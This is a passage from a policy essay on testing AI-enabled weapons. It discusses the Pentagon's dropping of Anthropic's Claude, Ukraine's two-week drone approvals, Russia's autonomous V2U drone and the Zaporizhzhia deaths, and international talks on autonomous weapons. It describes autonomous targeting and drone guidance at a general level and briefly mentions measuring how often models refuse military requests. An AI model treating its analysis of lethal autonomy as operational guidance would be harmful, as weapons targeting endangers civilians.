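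The majority, like Amodei, worries that Claude is unpredictable. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei concluded that nobody should let the model fire a weapon by itself, while the judges saw a reason to let the Pentagon drop the supplier. But the models that replaced Claude are also black boxes, so excluding Claude doesn't make the Pentagon's software any more predictable. Testers could measure how often each model refuses a legitimate military request, just as they measure how often it misidentifies a lorry.

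On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They argued that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a ban. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

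Congress has done less. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would give the committee the Minab report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft also includes a provision meant to force its release. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials meant to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, and it does not appear to have been released since. For months, officials had described the investigation as nearly complete. Because the House deadline would start only on completion, the Pentagon could withhold the report by not finishing it. Neither provision covers what a supplier may refuse. In Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen argues that setting such limits is Congress's job.

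### When the supplier knows more than the buyer

In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that Maven had moved off Claude "months ago". He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But people who spoke to the BBC said that the Pentagon kept using Claude, including for operations against Iran, until about a week before it announced a complete stop. Outsiders therefore can't tell which model helped to prepare targets in a given month. Speed and popularity are weak evidence that the new models make fewer mistakes.

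Michael has good reason to want several suppliers, since a military that depends on one is in trouble if that company falls behind. On 1 May the Pentagon went from one approved supplier to eight for its most secret networks. But each new model changes the weapon and requires new tests, and War on the Rocks says the Pentagon has not expanded its testing capacity to match. If all eight companies released a new version every three months, there would be 32 versions a year, and the invented army in the worked test programme needed 150 days to test one.

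The maker of a language model also knows it far better than the buyer does. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and where the model fails in the company's tests, and some of this information never reaches the officer who uses Maven.

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires that no supplier be able to disable or materially change a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps testers because the version they tested stays in use, but it could also delay fixing a dangerous fault that the supplier has discovered.

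Models with published parameters are another option. Sankar says the Pentagon now uses some, including Nvidia's Nemotron. The Pentagon can run such a model on its own computers, keep it unchanged and test it for as long as it likes, but the maker can't see how the model performs there.

Suppliers rarely ask for limits on how their products are used. The V-22's managers had reasons to put off difficult tests, and its contractors had reasons to start production early. Anthropic said publicly that its product was unfit for a use its customer wanted to keep open, and lost the customer. The company may have gained some reputation from this, but its statement is more believable than a sales claim. A buyer that takes seriously the duty to test weapons before use would ask for the evidence behind the statement and run its own tests, whatever it thought of the contract terms.

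The Pentagon's response gives other suppliers a reason to keep quiet about their doubts. Future contracts could reduce this risk by requiring suppliers to disclose their test results and known failures, and by barring the government from excluding suppliers for disclosing them. The government would still decide how to use the model, so this would probably not have satisfied Anthropic, which wanted a binding limit. Officials could still ignore the warnings, but testers would know which failures to look for first.

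## Ukraine's drones and testing in combat

Ukraine has been defending itself against a much larger army since February 2022, so it can't spend 150 days testing each new drone. Its defence ministry approves many of them in about two weeks, and soldiers discover the remaining faults in combat. This makes Ukraine the hardest case for the first duty, which requires a state to test AI-enabled weapons rigorously before fielding them.

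### Approval in two weeks

According to *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, a finished prototype usually took one to two years to enter service before 2022. The maker ran factory tests, the weapon went through state trials, and a military commission compared the results with the original requirements. The weapon then received a NATO stock number (a step called codification) and permission for use. Few weapons completed this process. The defence minister said in 2021 that the state had met only 13% of the General Staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment between 2014 and 2020.

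A new weapon now needs only the last step, an approval that lets units use it in battle before the army formally adopts it. Makers test their own products, or use a state range if they can't. Requests to approve drones and jamming equipment go to the General Staff's directorate for unmanned systems, which runs the necessary tests and can issue the approval. The maker also submits five documents covering purpose, specifications, design and test results, which a ministry commission reviews. Approval can still take up to three months, but drones often receive it in two weeks.

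The state may do very little of the testing itself. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry announces introduction of simplified procedure for admission to operation* reports that the ministry can approve a drone for use after joint tests or after studying the characteristics its maker declares. According to an early count in Mind.ua's *It started working*, the ministry had approved 108 of the 354 weapons submitted and was still studying 199.

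The government relaxed the rules again on 2 March 2026, according to *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*, a note by the law firm Sayenko Kharenko. Makers now approve their own technical specifications. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explains in *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification* that a maker's quality certificate is enough for the army to buy its drones, and that the maker takes full responsibility for quality.

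Reports from the front then replace longer trials. Manufacturers put QR codes on their drones that soldiers can scan to reach the support team, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Units can also buy drones directly with state money, so a unit that dislikes one model can order another. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a soldier told Steckler.

Combat can test a drone much faster than a test programme can. Steckler reports that Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day. A model that made up only 1% of them would take about a month to fly as many missions as the invented army's 150-day test programme, and it would fly them against an enemy who was really trying to stop it.

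Front-line reports are much better evidence of whether a drone works for its user than of whether it harms anyone else. Pilots have every reason to report a drone that drops out of the sky, but they may never find out that one hit the wrong car, and the people in the car have no support team to report it to.

### What the AI does and doesn't do

On most Ukrainian drones with AI, the software takes over only after a person has chosen the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how this works on the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems. The pilot flies the drone by video, finds a target and locks on. The software then steers, following vehicles at up to 80 km/h, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Pilots often lose control in the last moments of the flight because portable Russian jammers protect a circle of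 only 200 to 300 metres.

CSIS reports that AI guidance raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. These numbers come from interviews rather than a controlled trial, and some of the people interviewed make the equipment. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots reach the target 30–50% of the time without AI, so guidance would roughly double their success rate, while a poor pilot's might increase fivefold.

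A drone counts as reaching its target if it lands within what soldiers call a "reasonable radius". It will probably hit the tank, though not its weakest point. A loose radius matters little in an open field, but in a village street the drone could hit the house beside a military lorry instead of the lorry.

The software mostly doesn't judge whether the target is lawful. Steckler notes that existing systems struggle to tell a combatant from a civilian, or a working vehicle from a destroyed one, and that the best recognition models perform about 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which strongly suggests that the drones still need human operators.

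AI guidance was rare at first. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it acquired that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance.

In 2024 Ukraine apparently sent ten quadcopters to the front in a fully autonomous "Terminator Mode", according to a drone maker's account in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". This is one manufacturer's account, given at a press event. If it is accurate, the inspection could show what the drones had hit, but not what else they might have attacked if it had been there.

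### What went wrong in combat

The American Switchblade, a small drone that circles until it attacks, did badly in Ukraine. Steckler blames gaps in its initial testing that left it unprepared for heavy jamming, but he gives no figures for its performance. The Pentagon still chose it for Replicator, a programme meant to deliver thousands of expendable drones by August 2025. Replicator delivered hundreds, mostly Switchblades at about $100,000 each.

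Skydio's X2, an American reconnaissance drone, failed for a similar reason. Skydio told CSIS that the X2 used fixed radio frequencies because it followed Pentagon requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan. The company says it had warned about this. Such a drone can pass verification but fail validation because its specification was written for a different war. Skydio made more than 30 visits to Ukraine and built a successor that resists jamming.

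A realistic test doesn't have to take years. In 2024 another American company, Shield AI, flew its V-BAT reconnaissance drone at a Ukrainian range with seven powerful jammers running at once. The drone passed, and Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 km into contested territory, where it found an air-defence battery for rocket artillery to strike. All three cases support premise 2, that testing lowers the risk. They also suggest that a short test with real jammers is more useful than a long one without them.

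The commander of Ukraine's drone forces has said that Ukraine's own jamming also frequently disrupts its drones. Steckler describes the front as rife with friendly fire, but gives no examples and doesn't attribute it to AI. No public count seems to separate software errors from pilot errors.

Drone operators have killed many civilians in this war, often deliberately. Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 Russian drone strikes in and around Kherson that appeared to target civilians or civilian property deliberately. The pilots could see what they were attacking, so better testing would only have made their drones more deadly.

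On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage told the New York Times that operators had sent it towards a particular petrol station, where its software was to choose the target. The Insider reports that the drone's makers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, whom Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reported Killed Ukrainian Civilians* names as Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

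More testing might have fixed the navigation, but a drone that worked perfectly would have blown up gas tanks at a city petrol station and might well have killed more people. The first duty covers the danger from a working drone, as well as the faulty navigation, only because it includes a legal review. Reviewers should have asked whether anyone could lawfully use such a weapon in a city.

### Why delay can be the greater danger

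The strongest objection to the duty to test AI weapons before use is that a state fighting for survival also loses lives by waiting. Suppose a brigade launches 100 piloted drones a day at attacking vehicles and 15 reach their targets. A new guidance module would raise that to 75 if it works and, on a pessimistic assumption, cut it to zero if it doesn't. Fielding the module today would therefore gain 60 hits a day if it works and lose 15 if it doesn't, so the brigade would gain hits on average if the module has more than a one in five chance of working.

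Even a smaller chance may be enough, because the brigade can return to its old drones after one bad day but can keep a good module for months. If the module works, 150 days of testing would mean 9,000 fewer hits, and some of the vehicles that got through would kill Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. For this module, the soldier who told Steckler that his unit drops what fails has the stronger argument.

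But the calculation includes only hits and misses, so whether it holds depends on what happens when the weapon fails. If a drone misses, the unit that launched it bears most of the consequences and is well placed to decide whether the risk is worth taking. Even then, the failure has to do little harm. Steckler recalls that American marines in Vietnam had to rely on the M-16, a hastily fielded rifle that was prone to fail, and that the US Army issued untested body armour in the early 2000s. By the time new armour has let a bullet through, it is too late for the soldier to switch back to the old armour.

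Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, so a drone that hits a different tank from the one its pilot chose does no special wrong to that tank's crew. But the laws of war protect soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, and nobody can call off a drone that has lost its link. This danger lasts for the final part of one flight with lock-on guidance, and much longer with a drone that searches for its own targets.

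Civilians are in the worst position, because they had no say in the decision to field drones early and switching to another model can't reverse their deaths. Some also gain from early fielding, since families in cities behind Ukrainian lines are safer if the drones at the front work. Families in occupied towns run much of the same risk from faulty drones but get less of the protection, at least in the short term.

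An army needs more evidence for a more autonomous weapon. If a pilot has just chosen a lorry, testers mainly have to show that the software will stay on that lorry, but a drone that searches alone could mistake any object in the area for a target. In the worked test programme, an analyst could reject the software's many false alarms. A drone that attacked the first thing it flagged in the same countryside would be wrong about five times out of six.

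### Supreme emergency

Just war theorists have long debated whether extreme danger can suspend the rules of war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a political community may break the ban on attacking civilians in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is imminent and catastrophic and nothing else will avert it. He thought Britain could claim this when it stood nearly alone against Nazi Germany and had few ways to strike back except by bombing cities. He denied that it still could later in the war, when it had powerful allies and other means of fighting, though most of the bombing happened then.

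Many philosophers reject the exception altogether. Some hold that nobody may deliberately kill innocent people, whatever the stakes. C. A. J. Coady objected that Walzer gives states a privilege he would refuse to other groups that face destruction, such as a persecuted minority.

Shortening a test programme is much easier to justify than bombing cities, because it doesn't involve killing civilians on purpose. Ukraine accepts a somewhat higher risk of accidents in order to save lives, and ordinary just war theory already allows some risk to civilians when the military gain is proportionate. So someone who entirely rejects supreme emergency as a justification could still accept a two-week approval for lock-on guidance.

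Walzer's two conditions are still useful as limits. One is that the danger must be imminent, as Ukraine's plainly was in 2022. But an emergency lasting more than four years leaves time to test later versions of a weapon, even if the first ones had to go straight to the front. Much of Ukraine's system is meant to be temporary. The shortened approvals are valid only in wartime, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ministry of Defence simplifies regulations for using UAVs*, sets the suspension of certain flight rules to end three months after martial law does. Yet the March 2026 reform, in the fifth year of the war, gave makers more control over their own standards, when one might have hoped they would have less.

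The excuse also depends on who created the danger. Russia's army needs working drones as badly as Ukraine's does, but Russia invaded and could end the emergency by withdrawing. Its soldiers' need for protection doesn't give it the same right to put Ukrainian civilians at risk.

### How Russia has responded

The war has produced a fast competition in drones, and much of it supports pessimism about the second duty, to avoid leading rivals to field untested weapons. Russia's Molniya drone began in volunteers' garages and received state funding after proving effective in battle, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026). A basic Molniya cost about $300, compared with about $50,000 for the more sophisticated Lancet. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the second Molniya model and 400 Lancets.

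All the Molniyas now in mass production carry simple AI guidance. Once an operator has locked on, it follows a moving object that stands out from its background. This method is cheap and hard to jam, but the software doesn't recognise tanks or lorries, so it could not detect its lock slipping from an army lorry to a passing bus.

Russia's V2U drone goes much further, searching for and selecting its own targets with a trained vision model on an Nvidia computer. A Ukrainian specialist quoted in the Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using 30 to 50 a day and training the AI in the process. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, but those from October and November had no communication equipment. Removing the modem makes the drone nearly immune to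 jamming, but the drone can no longer send back pictures of what it attacked, so Russia will have learnt less from each flight as the V2U became more autonomous.

CSIS concluded in April 2026 that Russia had kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties, so the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, which The Insider calls the first documented ones from an experimental autonomous drone, may not have been the first. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-generated database entry and so a weak source, mentions attacks on groups of people at markets. Autonomy at this level is still unusual. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) notes that both sides had previously used machine vision at scale only for the final approach to a target an operator had chosen.

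This looks like evidence for premise 4, that a threatened rival may field weapons without adequate testing, but the threat that mattered was jamming. Each side jams the other's radio links, so each makes its drones do more on their own. Ukraine could hardly have prevented this by describing its drones more modestly or publishing its test procedures, and it had no duty to stop jamming the drones that were attacking it. Not all of Russia's response involved less testing, since Rubikon, the elite drone organisation it built after Ukraine's early successes, combines combat with research, tests and training.

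Reassurance about testing can do very little between two states already at war, but Ukraine and its partners can still influence how other countries behave.

### What spreads to countries at peace

Foreign companies test weapons in Ukraine. According to Steckler, drones from firms owned by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, have flown thousands of missions there. Testing in combat can produce better weapons than testing in a peacetime laboratory. In the first phase of a Pentagon drone competition, a Ukrainian design built with a British partner scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. But when a company from a country at peace tries out an immature weapon in Ukraine, the company gets the data and Ukrainians suffer when it fails. The emergency justifies that only if the weapon is for Ukraine's defence and its army wants it.

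Ukraine has also begun to open its arms exports. According to Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine introduces a special mechanism for arms exports*, the new route covers goods that the defence ministry has adopted or codified. Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine introduces a controlled arms export framework* (2026) puts the minimum contract at about $340,000. Codification, which now rests partly on a maker's own specifications, can therefore help a drone reach a foreign army, and a buyer may take it for proof that Ukraine's government has tested the drone thoroughly. CMS, another law firm, lists restrictions on which countries are eligible and guarantees about how buyers will use the weapons, but none of these requires new tests for the buyer's conditions.

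Ukraine's methods are spreading to other countries along with its weapons. CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* urges the United States to learn from Ukraine's fast evaluation and buying, and *Learning from Ukraine’s Adaptive Governance in the Defence Sector* (2026) considers what a largely peacetime Europe could adopt. Some of this is harmless. Defense One describes how Sweden developed and evaluated a defence against drones in 84 days, partly by reusing proven components, which reduces the testing still needed. Closer contact between soldiers and engineers would also improve almost any programme.

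Criminals are also learning to use drones. Kempkey and colleagues cite a rise in drone attacks by Mexican cartels, from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, and reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion for drone training. The rise came before those reports, so the war can't be shown to have caused it. So far, human skill has spread rather than AI.

### Where the exception stops

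The emergency exception is most convincing for a drone like the VGI-9, because a pilot chooses the target, most failures are misses, the unit can change to another drone the next day, and people would die almost at once if it waited. Even then, a few days of testing at a range with jammers, decoys and other traffic near the target would catch the worst faults, and two weeks is enough time for that. Ukraine could also ask pilots to report wrong hits through the same QR codes, without punishing them for honest mistakes, so that it learns something about civilian harm from all those missions.

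The exception does not cover drones that select their own targets where civilians are likely to be. Their failures kill people who took no part in the decision, and front-line reports may never reveal those failures. Ukraine's ten drones are a borderline case. A small trial might be defensible over a stretch of front that Ukraine's army had good reason to believe contained only soldiers, provided that somebody watched the drones and could stop them.

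Ukraine's exception doesn't apply to the United States, Sweden and other countries at peace, however good their reasons for buying faster. They have time to run the tests that Ukraine skipped, and they can start from a record of which drones failed there and why. An American commander who expects a war with China in a few years has a reason to begin testing now, because finding the time will be much harder once the war starts.

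## Declarations and talks between states

Governments at peace can try to reassure one another about their weapons, which Ukraine could hardly do with Russia during an invasion. Premise 5 is that a state can make a rival feel less threatened without giving up too much of its own security. Since 2023, governments have tried a declaration, a series of summits, talks at the United Nations and a dialogue between the United States and China. So far they have not agreed on any binding rule about testing.

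### What reassurance would cost

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* proposes measures that range from milder language to foreign inspection. Most are confidence-building measures. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain that such measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation, while arms control sets agreed limits on weapons. They think it may be too early for arms control on AI, because countries are still working out what they want from the technology.

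Regan and Davidovic discuss costs mainly for the sharing of technical information, but the other measures have costs too:

| Measure | What the state gives up | What a rival can check |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained language | Some deterrence, and a useful argument for funding at home | Anything officials say in public |
| Published principles | Very little | The text, but not whether anyone follows it |
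| Shared definitions | The freedom to define its own weapons out of the rules | The text |
| Openness about test procedures | Clues to what its weapons are meant to do | Whether test ranges and staff exist, but few results |
| Codes of conduct | Some freedom in how its forces operate | Behaviour that the rival's own forces can see |
| Inspection | Secrets about performance and weak points | What inspectors see on the day |
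| Areas closed to autonomous weapons | The use of those weapons there | Whether a craft is present, but often not who controls it |

The easiest measures mostly give a rival documents to read. More convincing measures are harder to carry out and still leave gaps. Suppose two states agree to keep autonomous patrol boats out of a strait. A remote-controlled boat looks the same as one that steers and shoots on its own, so neither navy could tell whether the other was keeping the agreement. A ban on all uncrewed boats would be much easier to check, but each navy would then have to risk sailors in the strait or stay away.

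Which weapons an agreement covers also depends on how it defines "autonomous". An agreement would cover most of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine if the word includes drones that follow a target their pilot has already chosen, but very few if it means only drones that search for their own targets. Each government has a reason to push for a definition that leaves out the weapons it relies on.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

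The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Under the final version, released that November, states should test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses and keep checking it for as long as it is in service. If a system keeps learning, they should ensure that it has not lost critical safety features. States should also carry out legal reviews, train operators and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The final version dropped an earlier draft's commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

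On paper, the declaration comes close to the first duty, which is to test AI weapons before use. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Most of the endorsers were American allies or partners, so fear of the United States was unlikely to make them rush out untested weapons. The declaration may still help allies fight beside one another, which matters because an American Patriot battery killed a British crew in 2003. But it has no inspectors, reporting requirement or penalty, and there has been little public sign of further work on it since the American government changed in 2025.

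The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began with broad support and then lost some of it. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 endorsed a more practical "blueprint", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a set of principles that included thorough testing. The United States and China both declined to endorse them.

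Some delegates blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe, which made governments wary of signing anything jointly, so it would be wrong to conclude that 50 governments rejected tests. The American refusal did not change any American testing rule. But endorsing the document would have imposed almost no burden on the United States, and it declined less than a month after Hegseth's strategy had listed testing among the possible "blockers" to AI. Together, the refusal and the strategy would have given a Chinese planner some evidence about whether the Pentagon still took testing seriously.

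No government is publicly known to have changed how it tests a weapon because of the declaration or the summits. The American part of the declaration mostly described what the Pentagon already required, since the department had reissued its directive on autonomous weapons a few weeks before the launch. Despite the declaration, the Pentagon cut most of the civilian posts in its operational test office two years later. Smaller countries with no policy of their own may have borrowed from the text, which would be a modest gain, but no case is well documented.

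### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

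The treaty's review conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, was supposed to decide the next step. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Talks ran into the early hours of 21 November. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that delegates gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status.

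The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. It commits the parties to working on a text. But China and Russia plan to begin automating their forces on a large scale in a period that also starts in 2028, so their armies may have bought the weapons before any rules exist.

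LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian account based partly on the Guardian's reporting, says that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits. Ukraine, though heavily dependent on drones, was among the countries that supported a binding protocol or would have accepted one. This may be because a person still chooses the target for most of Ukraine's AI drones, whereas Russia's V2U searches for its own targets.

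Support for some kind of negotiation is much wider than support for binding rules. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads as a call to negotiate an instrument. The General Assembly votes by majority, so Russia and the United States cannot block a resolution there by themselves. Some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare for a process outside the forum that decides by consensus, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines this way. A separate process could produce stronger rules more quickly, but probably without the countries that make the most advanced weapons.

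### The case for a ban

Many supporters of a treaty think the first duty, to test AI weapons before use, starts from the wrong question. They believe some decisions to kill should not be left to a machine, however well it performs. When a drone attacks anyone who matches a stored pattern, nobody has considered the particular person who dies. Tests can measure how often the drone mistakes a farmer for a soldier, but this objection would remain even if it never did.

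The reply is that the farmer mainly wants to stay alive. If careful tests showed that a drone made half as many mistakes as tired gunners did, more civilians would die if an army refused to use it because of how the decision was made. Supporters of a ban can answer that this comparison leaves out who is responsible for a mistake and what happens once such weapons spread. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that armed groups and criminals could get hold of autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. A gang would not test its drones for civilian safety, even if the army that first developed them had.

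Supporters of a treaty disagree about what it should cover. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict all others. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found, also wants to ban weapons that target people, but its other category is weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. The seven states that sponsored the Geneva proposal left room for both prohibitions and restrictions. China has said that it supports a ban, but in 2022 it described the unacceptable weapons so narrowly that the ban might cover nothing an army would want. For example, it described them as weapons that nobody can stop once they start.

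The ICRC's first ban overlaps with the first duty, because whether a weapon's effects are predictable depends on how thoroughly its owner has tested it and where it will be used. Better evidence from its makers could move a weapon out of that ban, but not out of the ban on targeting people. Human control also needs testing, since a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado in 2003 even though its crew had formal control.

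The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was reportedly looking for propane tanks. Read literally, the second ban, on weapons that directly target people, would not cover it because it was targeting an object. The drone could still be prohibited if its effects counted as unpredictable. Otherwise, protecting civilians from such weapons would depend largely on the restrictions on other autonomous weapons, such as keeping them away from places where civilians gather.

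A ban that everyone obeyed would also keep states from pushing their rivals to skip tests, because no state would need to rush out a weapon that its rivals had given up. But a state that doubts its rivals will obey still has the same reason to rush, and the ban gives it a reason to do so in secret.

### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump made clear that this cooperation had limits, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

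The most relevant promise came on 10 November, when Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He was referring to models in general, not weapons, but the Pentagon has put a commercial language model into the software it uses to prepare targets, so better ways of testing such models could also be applied to weapons on both sides.

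Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. The understanding did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi said AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention a military rule. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

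This promise has little to do with testing, even if both governments keep it. An army could field untested software, have an officer approve each of its recommendations, and comply fully. Human approval did not prevent the strike on the school in Minab. The understanding does go further than the 2024 pledge by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from 聯合新聞網. By early December, neither government appeared to have said publicly whether it took place. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

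A quick message through the incident channel might stop a government from mistaking a drone's malfunction for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how bad an incident must be before they tell each other. Officials and experts have mostly discussed civilian examples, such as a rogue AI agent shutting down a hospital. Weapons add another problem, because a state could send a drone across a border on purpose and report a malfunction.

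An older arrangement between the two armed forces deals with weapons more directly. Since 1998 they have held regular talks on how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, and they reviewed those rules again in Shanghai in November 2026. These talks would be a sensible place to discuss uncrewed craft, because each side can see how the other's vessels behave without knowing anything about their software. But China suspended the talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024 (UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*). The two sides therefore went without them for 20 months, when an accident would have been especially dangerous.

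### Why tests are hard to verify

Arms control has often relied on things an inspector can measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked alike from the outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. The missiles' warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart without opening anything. No such instrument exists for AI. Researchers are trying to predict a model's behavior from its parameters, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between two governments.

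A state could try to prove a simpler claim, that its drones run the software it tested. Engineers can compute a fingerprint of a file, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file. The state would give its rival the fingerprint when the tests ended. Later, an inspector would pick a drone at random and ask for the fingerprint of the software on board.

If the drone's own computer supplies the fingerprint, it could be programmed to give the right one while running different software. If the inspector reads the memory chip directly, they could copy the software and study it for weaknesses. Once the inspector had left, a technician could load a different version within minutes. Armies also want to be able to update drones by radio, usually for good reasons, whereas nobody can change a missile's warheads that way. An army that updates its software every week would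 need to send out a new fingerprint every week. Even a genuine match shows only that the software is unchanged, not that anyone tested it properly.

Letting foreign observers watch the tests, as Regan and Davidovic suggest, would provide better evidence. But even the least demanding target in the worked test programme took 15 days of missions. An observer would have to stay throughout and help choose the conditions, since a state could otherwise show only the easy ones. The observer would then have a good idea of how far away the software can recognise a tank and what kind of netting fools it. Good evidence of testing is almost always evidence of capability too, and a state with a weak system may be as reluctant to reveal its capability as a state with a strong one.

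Outsiders can more easily check whether a state is able to test at all. Satellites can photograph test ranges, and governments can publish budgets, staff numbers and independent audits without describing any particular weapon. The United States already publishes much of this, so foreign planners can know that it has cut its test office. This openness is useful to rivals because it includes bad news. China could test every weapon thoroughly and still struggle to convince others that it had, because it has no public auditor whose criticism outsiders are used to reading.

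### Helping a rival to test

A state that wants its rival to test its AI weapons could also show it how. Regan and Davidovic admit that the state then has to weigh the danger of a rival with unreliable weapons against the danger of a rival with better ones.

Suppose a rival's recognition software wrongly nominates a civilian vehicle as a target in 1 mission in 50 and finds 60% of the military vehicles it should. Another state then shares better test methods, and the rival's engineers find enough faults to cut wrong nominations to 1 mission in 200 and raise detection to 70%. Over 1,000 wartime missions, each with one real military vehicle to find, the software would wrongly nominate 5 civilian vehicles instead of 20. It would also find 100 more of the sharing state's own vehicles, which that state's government would struggle to explain to its soldiers' families.

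The balance is better before a war, when the rival is not looking for targets and a safer system mainly reduces the risk that it will shoot down an airliner or start a conflict by firing on a patrol. Some methods also improve safety much more than combat performance. Advice on how to shut down a weapon that has left its operating limits would not help a rival find tanks, and neither would an agreed way of counting failures. A library of decoys and jamming signals would help a rival a great deal in combat, so a state should not share it.

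Nuclear weapons offer a precedent. In 1962 the Kennedy administration ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use one without a code from higher authority. American officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill Americans. That December the Pentagon's top lawyer, John McNaughton, described American safeguards in a public speech, partly for a Soviet audience. The Soviet Union later developed its own locks, though it is unclear how much the speech influenced this. In the 1990s the United States gave Russia armoured blankets and safer railway wagons for moving its warheads.

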